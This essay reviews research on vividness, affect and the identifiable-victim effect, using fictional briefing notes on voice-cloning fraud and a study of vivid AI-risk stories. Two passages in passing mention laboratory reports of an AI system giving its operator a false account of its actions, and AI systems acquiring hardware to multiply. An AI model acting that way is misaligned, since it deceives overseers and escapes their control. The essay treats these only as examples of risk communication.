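# Vividness, affect and the identifiable-victim effect in AI risk communication

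## What are vividness, affect and identifiability?

Risk communication means telling people about a danger so that they can decide what to do about it. People who communicate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can describe particular cases, such as a person whom a system harmed or a test in which a system misbehaved, or they can give figures that cover many cases. People often respond quite differently to cases and figures, and psychologists have been trying to explain why since the early 1970s. Three terms recur in their explanations. Vividness is the degree to which information is concrete, easy to picture, emotionally interesting and close in time or place. Affect is the good or bad feeling that something evokes in a person thinking about it. Identifiability is whether the audience knows which particular person a message is about.

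### One fraud, two briefing notes

Suppose a minister has to decide whether to require banks to delay large transfers by older customers, and two advisers each send a note about fraud with AI-cloned voices. Both notes are fictional examples.

In the Hale note, 74-year-old Edith Hale picks up the phone in her kitchen on a Tuesday in March and hears what sounds like her grandson crying. The caller says he has knocked down a cyclist and needs £9,000 before five o'clock. She drives to the bank. Fraudsters had produced the voice with software trained on a video her grandson had posted.

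The rate note is shorter. Last year fraudsters with cloned voices took money from about 40 in every 100,000 people over 65, and the median loss was £1,800.

Mrs Hale's case is anecdotal evidence, which is evidence from one or a few particular cases (political scientists call it episodic). The rate note is statistical evidence, meaning counts, rates or averages over many cases. Its figure of 40 in 100,000 is a base rate, which is how often something happens across a whole class of cases, before considering any particular one. In a country with 12 million people over 65, it comes to 4,800 victims a year. The minister knows these people only as a number. Researchers call them statistical victims, a term that also covers people who are only at risk. The notes are consistent, since Mrs Hale could be one of the 4,800. But she lost five times the median sum, which the minister could not learn from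 her story.

The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted the two kinds of victim in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". In his example, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an expensive operation to keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers flood the post office with small change to help her. But when the public hears that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die preventable deaths, few people cry or give money. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, credits Schelling's essay with the term "value of statistical life" and with the decisive move behind it, thinking about risks instead of individual lives. Schelling hoped this would keep him out of the moral argument about what a life is worth, but Banzhaf judges that it only made that argument thornier.

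Schelling's comparison is loose because the girl differs from the hospital patients in more than being a particular person. She is also a child, she will certainly die without the money, and her case has a date attached. A donor might be responding to any of these differences. The identifiable-victim effect is the claimed tendency to respond more strongly to one specific victim than to unidentified or statistical victims in the same need. It is hard to test because the need has to be the same in both cases. Experiments on identified victims have given mixed results, which is why the definition includes "claimed".

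### Taking a vivid message apart

The usual definition of vividness, from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in 1980, combines concreteness, imagery, emotional interest and closeness. "£9,000 before five o'clock" is more concrete than "financial loss". The kitchen gives the reader something to picture, and the crying grandson adds emotional interest. A call last March in the minister's own constituency is closer in time and place than one ten years ago on another continent. A message can have some of these qualities without the others. A diagram of how voice-cloning software works is concrete and easy to picture but stirs no emotion. The sentence "you could lose your savings" will interest a pensioner a good deal but gives them nothing to picture.

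Identifiability is a separate property, as two edits to the Hale note show. If the note left out her name but kept the kitchen, the crying and the deadline, it would be about as vivid as before, though its subject would now be an unidentified woman. Cutting everything except a file number, "victim 3,112", would remove all the vividness, but the number would still refer to a particular person already selected by chance or by a clerk. In some experiments, that is enough for a victim to count as identified.

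Singularity, meaning whether there is one victim or many, is also a separate variable. Six pensioners, each with a name and a photograph, are all identifiable, but a reader who would worry about one of them may not worry six times as much about the group. Story form, the arrangement of events so that one leads to the next and then to an outcome, is another separate variable. The rate note could be written as a story without any victim (the fraud appears, the banks respond, the fraudsters adapt), and a photograph with a name under it shows a victim without telling a story. Charity appeals, news features and testimony to legislatures usually combine all of these, so when such a message works, nobody can tell from the message alone which element was responsible.

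### Availability

One case in 4,800 is almost no evidence of how common a fraud is, but the minister may finish the Hale note believing the fraud is more common than they had thought. The best-known explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) set it out in *Availability*, using ten studies. They considered it a generally sensible shortcut, because frequent things tend to be easier to recall or imagine. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes an example easy to bring to mind.

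In their clearest example, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K in third place as words that start with K. But 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that a letter appears first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. They made this mistake because it is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. Since few people have feelings about these letters, the study also shows that availability can mislead without emotion.

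The events that worry a minister often can't be counted the way words in a text can. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of a particular divorce or recession by searching memory for similar cases, or by constructing a scenario, a story that leads from the present to the event, and judging the event more likely the easier the scenario is to construct. In their examples, a driver who passes an overturned car thinks a crash more probable for a while, and a filmgoer who watches a malfunction start a nuclear war comes out thinking such a war more probable. Tversky and Kahneman appealed to their readers' own experience for both examples and ran no experiment on either, so the examples illustrate the theory but are not evidence for it.

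They also noticed an opposite error. In a 1962 monograph on flood plains, the geographer Robert Kates had found that managers treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they should worry about. Someone who judges risk by the cases that come to mind will underrate a harm that has never happened, and much of the worry about AI concerns such harms.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to causes of death. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters pairs drawn from a list of 41 causes, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a random American, and how many times more likely it was. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose strokes. The students' average estimate was that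 accidents were 25 times as deadly as strokes. The students also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people.

In a further experiment, people estimated the number of deaths from each cause directly. Their estimates had correlations of about 0.9 with the true figures, but those figures spanned a range of almost a million to one, so individual estimates could still be very wrong. People overestimated deaths from botulism, floods and homicide, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, stroke and heart disease. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed these errors to lopsided newspaper coverage and the memorability of sensational deaths. Explaining these influences to people did not help. In one trial, the researchers showed students earlier wrong answers and asked them to do better. Students who had first read about the effects of publicity and memorability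 improved on 53.8 per cent of the answers, compared with 52.4 per cent for students who had not.

Textbooks took from this work the lesson that headlines distort people's sense of what kills. That lesson may be wrong, or at least the effect may be much weaker than textbooks suggest. Lichtenstein and colleagues had drawn their conclusion about dramatic deaths by inspecting the data, without a statistical test. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran the test on their data and on a German and a Swiss dataset that used the same causes of death. The media heavily over-represented dramatic causes in all three countries, but people overestimated them only in the American data from the 1970s. Across the three datasets combined, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one. The number of deaths that people could recall among their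 own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates.

Pachur takes this as a refinement of the availability heuristic, in which people do go by the examples they can recall but discount those they know only from the news. The samples were small (45 Germans and 85 Swiss), and Pachur's method, which compares rankings, would miss subtler distortions. The finding also concerns only estimates of frequency, so coverage may still affect how worried people are or what they want governments to deal with. Almost everyone has known somebody who died of heart disease, but few officials are likely to know anyone whom an AI system has badly hurt, so for AI they may lack the more trustworthy sample that Pachur's respondents seem to have used. People may then rely on the news instead, but these data cannot show whether they do.

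### Affect

People use the affect heuristic when they judge the risks and benefits of a thing by how good or bad they feel about it. *Risk Perception and Protective Behaviors During the Rise of the COVID-19 Outbreak* gives the example of nuclear power, where whether people find it good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, best predicts how risky and how beneficial they think it is. A minister who feels anxious after reading the Hale note may call voice cloning dangerous because of that feeling, without recalling any other case.

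Availability and affect are hard to tell apart, since a case that comes easily to mind is often an upsetting one. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to separate them by experiment. The 143 American participants each judged 11 causes of death. For each cause, the computer randomly chose whether to ask for two or eight people they knew who had died of it, and whether to show an upsetting picture, such as a car crash or a cancerous stomach lining. Participants then estimated the yearly number of American deaths from that cause and said how much public money the state should spend to prevent one such death.

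Asking for eight deaths raised the median estimate from 25,000 to 30,000 and the median sum of money from 40,000 to 50,000. The pictures changed neither answer. Efendić cautiously concluded that availability may matter more than affect.

The caution is right, because the pictures shifted people's feelings by only about one point on a scale from 0 to 100, as one might expect when the topic is already death from cancer. The memory manipulation was small but still stronger than the emotional one, so its larger effect does not tell us which heuristic is stronger. The memory result is also hard to interpret. In more than 60 per cent of the judgments, people could think of nobody who had died of the cause in question, so asking for eight names may have worked partly by hinting that the cause is common. Efendić found no significant effect within those judgments, which is some evidence against that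 explanation.

A supplementary analysis is more interesting for people who advise governments. Efendić ignored the experimental conditions and looked at how many deaths people had recalled and how bad they said they felt. The number of recalled deaths predicted the estimated death toll much better than the feeling did, but only the feeling predicted the amount of money. An earlier study by Pachur and two colleagues had found a weaker version of the same pattern. If this pattern holds up, the Hale note could raise the amount the minister wants to spend while leaving the minister's estimate of the fraud rate roughly unchanged.

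Researchers have names for other things that can happen once newspapers report a case like Mrs Hale's. Readers show probability neglect if they dwell on how dreadful it would be to lose everything and give little weight to how likely that is. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that draws policymakers' attention to a problem, such as a wave of these frauds that made parliament notice voice cloning. In an availability cascade, each round of discussion makes the fraud seem more plausible and so prompts another round. Warning fatigue is a decline in people's response to repeated warnings, as when bank customers who have had nine leaflets and no suspicious calls stop reading the leaflets. Finally, someone may accuse the adviser who chose Mrs Hale's case of manipulation, which is roughly influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's reasoning, although the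 exact definition is disputed.

### Four kinds of vivid evidence about AI

Mrs Hale is hypothetical, but a real case like hers can show that a harm has happened to someone in ordinary life, outside the laboratory, and that any safeguards in place failed at least once. This holds only if the causal story is true (the caller might have been a good mimic with no software). The case doesn't show how often the harm happens, and it is probably not typical, because advisers and journalists look for cases that will hold attention.

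The adviser could instead clone the minister's own voice in the meeting. This is one form of risk demonstration, a live, recorded or reported display of an AI system doing something harmful or alarming, used as evidence of a risk. It provides an existence proof, an example that shows something can happen but not how often it does. One example is enough to refute a sceptic who thinks the thing is impossible, but it is much weaker evidence against a sceptic who thinks it is rare. The minister can't tell from one success whether the cloning works every time or failed 50 times in rehearsal. The demonstration also doesn't show whether criminals use the method or whether a bank would stop the payment.

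Reported laboratory episodes are also risk demonstrations, but they reach the audience second-hand. Researchers put a system in a test situation, it does something alarming, such as giving its operator a false account of its own actions, and a report of the run circulates. Such an episode can show that a behaviour arises under stated conditions, even when nobody asked for it, which a staged display seldom can. Another advantage over the victim and the live display is that researchers can repeat the test and measure how often the behaviour occurs. If it occurs in 12 of 1,000 runs, its rate in the test is 1.2 per cent. Estimating its rate in the world from that figure requires knowing how often the world resembles the test. When people retell the episode as a story, the rate is also the first detail they leave out.

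Fictional scenarios are different because nothing in them has happened. A good one can show that a chain of events is coherent and identify links that need checking, but it can't show that the chain is likely. Suppose a scenario needs five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before. The whole sequence then has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8^5), and every extra step lowers that chance even as it makes the story easier to picture. The disaster itself can be more likely than any one story about it, because there may be other routes to it. But those routes are easy to miss. Tversky and Kahneman warned that once people have one specific scenario in mind, they may not think of others, particularly ones that end differently.

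## Does one identified victim move people more than a statistic?

Schelling's example of a girl who needed an operation was hypothetical, but real cases seem to support his point. In late 1987, 18-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. For years, writers on risk and public policy cited such cases as examples of the identifiable-victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, made what they believed was the first systematic attempt to explain it.

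### Four candidate causes

"Explaining the Identifiable Victim Effect" (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) begins with four differences between a child trapped in a well, such as Jessica McClure, and a statistic. The first is vividness, since television viewers saw Jessica's picture and her parents' tears. The second is certainty. The child will die unless someone acts, whereas statistical deaths are a matter of probability, and people tend to think a certain loss is worse than a gamble with the same average loss. (Most would rather take a 50:50 chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure.) The third is the proportion at risk within the reference group, the people among whom victims are counted. Jessica was one out of one, but a year's plane-crash victims are a few among millions of passengers. The fourth is timing. Rescuers act after an accident, whereas prevention has to come before it, when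 nobody yet feels responsible for a particular person.

Jenni and Loewenstein wrote two short scenarios for each cause, which differed in that feature but involved the same number of lives. In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to deal with each scenario, and other questions separated the two scenarios in each pair.

| Possible cause | Rated the predicted scenario higher | Rated the other scenario higher | Rated both equally |
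|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Proportion of the reference group | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Timing (after the event) | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Only the proportion scenarios moved most people in the predicted direction. In these, one road-safety programme would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads each year, and the other would save all 25 who die at a single interchange. A separate group of 41 people saw the scenarios side by side, which made it obvious that both programmes saved 25 lives. They still preferred the interchange programme by 21 to 3, with 17 indifferent. In that group, the preference for saving victims who were certain to die shrank to 11 to 8, so people may not endorse that preference once they notice it.

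Vividness surprisingly had no effect, so Jenni and Loewenstein tested it more strongly in a second study with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport. Participants read a news story about someone trapped in a collapsed garage after an earthquake, then said how strongly they would support closing a busy nearby highway to reduce the danger. Some read only about "a man" or "a woman". Others learned the victim's age, job and family circumstances, and some of these also saw a photograph. The extra detail did not significantly change support for closing the highway. Proportion mattered again, though with weaker statistical support (p < .06).

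They concluded that the identifiable-victim effect might be entirely a matter of proportion. I wouldn't treat that as settled, since, as they acknowledged, saving 25 out of 25 may sound more effective or believable than saving 25 out of 50,000. Proportion would also be an awkward basis for policy, because the reference group often depends on how someone describes the problem. An official can make the same 25 deaths a large or a tiny proportion by changing who is counted in the group.

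### The experiments that made the effect famous

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that proportion fully explained the effect. They wanted to identify a victim without revealing anything about them, because even a first name might raise or lower sympathy. In their game, students received $10 each and some then lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with a loser known only by number. They drew that number before deciding how much to give in one condition, and afterwards in the other.

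Students gave an average of $3.42 when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not. Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea in shopping centres and other public places in Pittsburgh, where they paid 234 people $5 for an unrelated survey and invited them to donate to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. People read a letter describing four families, in which the charity either had already chosen which family would get the house or had yet to choose. Donors never learned which family it was. They gave an average of $2.93 for a family already chosen and $2.33 for one still to be chosen, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = .05).

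Both experiments identified the victim as minimally as possible. They therefore provide evidence for the effect of identifiability itself, but little evidence about the photographs and life stories that most communicators have in mind.

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) tested separately whether it matters that a victim is identified and that there is only one. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, with the same total cost of treatment in both cases. Some students read only that the children were ill, while others also got ages, names or photographs. Students offered an average of 84 shekels for one child with an age, name and photograph, compared with 47 for one child without any of these details. They offered about 44 shekels for the group of eight, whether or not the children were identified.

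A second study, of 112 students, found the same pattern in willingness to give and in reported distress. In a third, 78 students could donate real money. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to an identified group. Kogut and Ritov inferred that people form a coherent impression of one person more readily than of a group, and feel more distress as a result. They also suggested that Jenni and Loewenstein might have found no effect of vividness in 1997 because each participant had considered several victims, and so might have thought about them as people think about a group.

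These samples were small and the donations varied widely. For example, a child identified only by age received an average of 26 shekels, less than the child with no details. That difference was not statistically significant and has no obvious explanation, so it gives some idea of how far chance could move the averages.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic report the best-known figures in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to complete a survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children. One version asked people to help Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. The other gave statistics about hunger affecting millions of people in several African countries. In the first study, with 121 people, the letter about Rokia raised $2.83 per person and the statistical letter raised $1.17.

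Half of the participants had first read a short lesson on the identifiable-victim effect. The lesson made giving more consistent by lowering the average gift to Rokia to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

In a version more relevant to anyone writing a briefing, another 159 people saw Rokia's story, the statistics or both. They gave an average of $2.38 after the story alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone and $1.43 after both. Adding the statistics to the story removed most of its advantage. Small and colleagues suggested that the statistics reminded donors of the people their money would not reach and made them rely less on their sympathy for Rokia. In a later study, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than people who had just described their feelings, which fits that account.

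In the first study, Small and colleagues asked people how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and the answers did not differ significantly between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. If sympathy was responsible for the extra $1.66 in donations, the people who read about Rokia should have reported more of it.

### What larger studies found

The Rokia letter also differed from the statistical letter in more than its focus on one victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that the Rokia letter had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help and concerned a child. The statistical letter listed facts about populations that included adults, and it had no picture or explanation of what a donation would do. Any of these differences could have affected giving.

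Hart and colleagues showed closely matched appeals to 1,085 Americans. The text described either one girl, Rokia, or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", and came with a child's photograph, a map or no image. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. Neither the number of victims nor the image significantly changed promised donations, feelings or willingness to volunteer. An earlier study of 924 people, which used appeals about one mother, five mothers or millions of mothers, also found no significant effect.

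Both studies measured support for government spending on the people in need, which matters more to policymakers than donations do. Earlier research had suggested that individual cases could reduce this support. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar had found Americans more favourable to welfare after reading about poverty in general than after reading about one poor person, and Hart had found more support for climate policy after a story about many polar bears than after a story about one. The 2018 experiments found no difference in either direction. In the first experiment, participants supported aid for mothers in the United States much more than aid for mothers in Kenya.

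A single null result can occur by chance, so the combined evidence is more useful. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found a very small average correlation (r = .05) between seeing an identified victim and helping. If half of the donors see a victim and half see a statistic, this corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual donations vary. The standard deviation in the Rokia experiments was roughly $2, so the expected difference would be about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 that Small and colleagues observed. A randomly chosen donor who saw the victim would give more than a randomly chosen donor who saw the statistic about 53 times in 100.

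An extra 20 cents per person might be useful to a charity that writes to a million people, but an effect that small can't usefully predict how one minister will respond to a briefing. Researchers would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, many times more than any of the early experiments had.

Even r = .05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same literature, corrected for this publication bias, and got r = .002, or less than one cent on the Rokia scale. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The exact figure matters less than the direction, because it is an average over several models, and those that assume an effect of exactly zero pull it down.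 But even without the correction, the three most statistically powerful studies in the meta-analysis found effects close to zero. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of .004.

Maier and colleagues also tried and failed to replicate the Rokia result. According to the entry on the original paper in FORRT's register of replications (*Sympathy and callousness*), identifiability explained .000 of the variation in giving, with a 95 per cent confidence interval up to .003, compared with .06 in the original study. The new result is clearly incompatible with an effect that large, but a correlation of r = .05, which would explain .0025 of the variation, falls just inside the interval.

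Another team repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study in 2019 with 1,835 Americans after exclusions, and also found no effect of identifiability, singularity or their combination on willingness to give, distress or empathic concern. Participants chose a hypothetical donation between $0 and $5. The average was about $3 and many chose the maximum, which left less room for a sympathetic victim to raise donations. That limit does not easily explain why distress, measured on a separate seven-point scale, showed no effect either.

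### What defenders can still claim

The most reasonable defence of the effect is that it exists only under certain conditions. Kogut and Ritov themselves suspected that it was limited to attractive victims from the donor's own group. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, Sabato and Kogut (2021) proposed that it also depends on mood, because cheerful people avoid sad stories that might spoil their mood. They showed 197 students sad, neutral or happy film clips before asking for donations to sick children. After sad clips, students gave 5.06 shekels to one identified child and 2.86 to children in general. After happy clips, students gave less to the identified child (4.44) than to children in general (5.64).

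I would not build a campaign on this evidence, which is thin. The interaction between mood and identifiability was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .08), and became significant only when Sabato and Kogut merged the sad and neutral groups. The merger was not arbitrary, because they had predicted that those two groups would behave alike.

Many of the failed studies used imaginary donations, while Small and her collaborators gave people real cash. Defenders of the effect can fairly raise this against the online replications, but it doesn't show that the effect holds in general, because Lesner and Rasmussen found no advantage for an identifiable victim in actual charity mailings.

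The claim that has held up best is that identifying a victim strengthens people's feelings. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with a total of 7,996 participants. In the studies that measured emotion, more identifying information produced stronger feelings but never increased hypothetical donations. In one, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer stirred more emotion than a description of a hospital's work but drew smaller donations.

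This complicates the pattern in Efendić's data, where people who felt worse about a cause of death wanted the state to spend more on preventing it. That was a correlation, since neither the feelings nor the spending preferences were manipulated. When Moche and colleagues deliberately strengthened the feelings, the amount of money did not increase. An identified victim may well leave an audience more upset, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that they are more willing to act.

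### An experiment on AI risk

Nearly all of this research concerns charity, where the victims already need help and the audience can give it. An identified victim might affect worry about AI differently. Tabi Ward studied that worry for an honours thesis, described in the post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. With Noetel and other colleagues, she wrote stories about several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to keep features such as length and tone consistent.

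The 1,794 participants, members of the public in the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose whichever story they read, and ended up slightly higher after stories about individuals than after statistical ones (b = -.06, p = .016; the negative sign means concern was lower in the statistical condition).

A difference of .06 on a scale with one-point steps is what you would get if six in every hundred readers moved up one step and the rest didn't move. The p-value implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about .01 to .11. Converted to a correlation, the result is also about .06, almost the same as Lee and Feeley's average before any correction for publication bias. Ward's team had enough participants to detect an effect this small. Concern rose after every kind of story, but that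 rise is hard to interpret without a comparison group that read nothing about AI, because people asked the same question twice may guess which answer the researchers hope for.

The team then examined why the individual stories worked better, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Readers had rated how vivid their story was and how controllable the risk seemed. The path through vividness accounted for -.04 of the total effect of -.06, and the path through perceived control for almost none. The remaining -.02 was not statistically significant, so the post describes the effect as fully mediated by vividness.

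The analysis does not establish that vividness explains the effect of an identified victim. The effect that remains after accounting for vividness is a third of the total, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the whole effect. More importantly, the researchers randomly assigned the type of victim but not the vividness, so readers who were alarmed by a story for some other reason, perhaps because it seemed realistic, might also have called it vivid. Jenni and Loewenstein varied the detail in their earthquake story while keeping the type of victim the same, and the detail had no reliable effect.

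The post also contradicts itself on its central point. The text says readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, but a figure caption says they found them less vivid. The caption is probably wrong. The team coded the statistical stories higher, so a negative path through vividness makes sense if those stories were less vivid and vividness increases concern. For the caption to be right, vividness would have to reduce concern about AI, which is the opposite of the post's conclusion.

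The most compelling story was about an individual victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. Unlike the others, which came from news reports, it described a hypothetical future event. This suggests that communicators can make a harm feel concrete before it happens, which matters for catastrophic risks that have no victims yet. But the story also differed from the others in subject and severity, so its success does not show that invented victims work as well as real ones.

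Ward's team also recommends analogies that are easy to imagine, such as AI systems earning money to rent more hardware until they form a "population" of billions. That may be good advice, but the experiment did not test such an analogy, which also has no identifiable victim. The team acknowledges that the experiment did not test decision-makers either. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The experiment measured their concern just after reading, which is closer to the feelings that Moche and colleagues shifted than to the donations, which did not change.

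## When does a story persuade better than a number, and for how long?

Ward's team advised people who talk about AI risk to make it vivid. Psychologists have long doubted that advice. Nisbett and Ross claimed in 1980 that vivid information sways people more than dull information. But two years later, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the effect "weak if existent at all".

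### Attention and belief

A story can hold someone's attention without changing what they believe. A minister may read the Hale note twice and skim the rate note, and still decide that delaying transfers would annoy customers more than it would hinder fraudsters. An adviser watching the minister read might think the story had worked. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes two experiments from 1988 in which Collins, Taylor and two colleagues found a similar illusion. Participants rated a vivid message as more persuasive, but it did not change their attitudes any more than a dull one.

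Vivid details can also make a message less persuasive. Frey and Eagly (1993) played 171 students an editorial in either concrete or abstract language, and the concrete version was less persuasive by nearly half a standard deviation. They suggested that the colourful material distracted listeners from the argument. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, proposed more generally that vividness helps or hurts depending on whether the information it brings to mind favours the message. For example, a striking story about a medical chatbot's mistake could remind a satisfied user of times the chatbot was right.

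Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. Without the most extreme results, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. With an attitude shift of 0.17, a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version would agree more than a randomly chosen reader of the dull version about 55 times in 100.

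Even the lower figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the averages needed to calculate its size, which tends to remove small effects. Small studies with large effects were also over-represented. They thought publication bias unlikely because the test for it just missed significance (p = .07 for attitudes and .09 for intentions), but results that close to significance are weak evidence against bias. The effect on attitudes was also smaller for negative topics, such as disease, than for positive ones, such as products for sale, and AI risk is a negative topic. Taylor and Thompson seem to have been right that the effect is weak, though it probably exists.

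Only three of these experiments compared statistics directly with a narrative or an anecdote. In one, with 118 Dutch internet users, the narrative raised intentions to protect their health by 2.22 standard deviations more than the statistics did. The other two measured attitudes, and the narrative did better by 0.12 in one while the statistics did better by 0.08 in the other. An average of such different results isn't much use to an adviser, who needs to know why they differ.

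### When emotions are engaged

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, proposes that anecdotes persuade better when people are emotionally engaged, which tends to happen when a threat is severe, concerns health or affects the audience personally. Statistics persuade better when the threat is mild, is unrelated to health or affects other people.

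A chatbot that advises patients on drug doses could cause severe medical harm, including to a minister who uses it, so the story of one poisoned patient should persuade better than an error rate. Voice-cloning fraud, by contrast, takes money, and its victims are mostly older than the minister, so the rate note should persuade better than the story of Mrs Hale. That prediction might reverse if the minister has an 80-year-old mother who answers every call. Many AI risks are harder to classify. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be severe and might affect the minister, but it isn't primarily a health issue, and the rule does not rank these features.

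The evidence for the rule is also weaker than an experiment would provide. Meta-analysts compare studies that different people designed for different purposes. Nobody randomly assigned the topics, so the health studies may have used better stories, or worse statistics, than the consumer-goods studies.

If the rule is right, it should worry policymakers, because they would neglect rates just when mistakes do the most harm. Three members of the team had already argued in a workshop paper, *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), that high stakes lead people to rely on anecdotes instead of more accurate statistics, although they expected this to depend on a person's thinking style. *UTA study* (Booth, 2020), a university press release about the meta-analysis, reports a similar conclusion about people who feel anxious and vulnerable.

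The choice between a story and a number also depends on what the adviser wants to change. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, found that statistics had more influence than narratives on beliefs and attitudes, but less on what people intended to do. Statistics would therefore be better for correcting a minister's estimate of the fraud rate, even if a story were better at getting the minister to act.

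Research on the environment gives narratives a larger role. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), found that narratives increased both perceived risk and intentions, and that video strengthened their effect on perceived risk. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances and was stronger when the figures were local. Perceived risk is partly a belief, so the effect of narratives on it is in some tension with the idea that statistics influence beliefs more than narratives do.

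Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that narratives generally persuaded better than other kinds of message, but the evidence was also mixed here when narratives were compared with statistics. An adviser could treat emotional engagement as a reason to expect a story to do better, but would be unwise to rely on it for a particular audience.

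### What people remember the next day

Most of these experiments measured persuasion within minutes. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, examined it a day later. They told participants about three hypothetical products. A computer had chosen how many of each product's reviews were positive, with every number equally likely, so a participant who knew nothing else should have guessed a 50 per cent chance that a random review was positive.

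Participants then received a statistic about one product, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. They received a story about a single randomly selected review of another product, and nothing about the third. In one story, a man called Justin found stale fish, collapsing sushi rolls and a rude waiter at a restaurant. Participants estimated the chance of a positive review for each product straight away and again the next day, and accurate estimates improved their odds of winning $30. On the second day they also wrote down whatever they remembered.

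Graeber and his co-authors measured how far each estimate moved from 50 per cent in the direction the information supported. The final sample had 985 people.

| | Movement straight away | Movement a day later | Share of the effect lost | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | about 33% | 61% |
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 73% | 27% |

(The version Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann published in 2024 gives 32 per cent for stories.) Correct recall here means remembering whether the information was a story or a statistic and whether it was positive or negative. Only 7 per cent of people could reproduce the exact statistic.

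At first, the statistic shifted participants' beliefs slightly more than the story did, and both shifts were close to the correct update under the laws of probability for someone starting from 50 per cent. The gap appeared because participants forgot the statistic, not because they overreacted to the story.

Emotion may explain some of this, but apparently not most of it. People correctly recalled 49 per cent of stories with neutral details and 55 per cent of those with mixed details, compared with 27 per cent of statistics. Graeber and colleagues think the main cause is interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. It is easy to forget which product had 4 good reviews out of 13, but harder to confuse the story about the rude waiter with another product's, because only the restaurant has waiters.

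Further experiments tested this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics widened as the number of products rose from one to three, then six. Stories lost more of their influence when they resembled one another. When people remembered the kind of information they had received and its direction, stories and statistics kept almost the same influence.

### From a briefing to a vote

Suppose a parliamentary committee hears the Hale note and the rate note on the same morning and votes on transfer delays three weeks later. If its members behaved like the participants, the rate would influence them slightly more at first, but by the next day the story would have more than twice as much influence as the rate. Politicians also deal with far more than six subjects in three weeks, which could increase the interference and widen the gap.

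The experiment stops after one day, however, so any estimate of the influence left after three weeks depends on an assumption about forgetting. If each effect shrank by the same fraction every day, the story's would fall from 18.3 points to 1.2 after a week and to almost nothing by the vote. The statistic's would practically disappear by the fourth day. If all the forgetting happened on the first day, the story would still be 6.7 points ahead of the statistic when the committee voted. Forgetting usually slows down over time, so the true figures are probably somewhere between these two cases, but one interval isn't enough to tell where.

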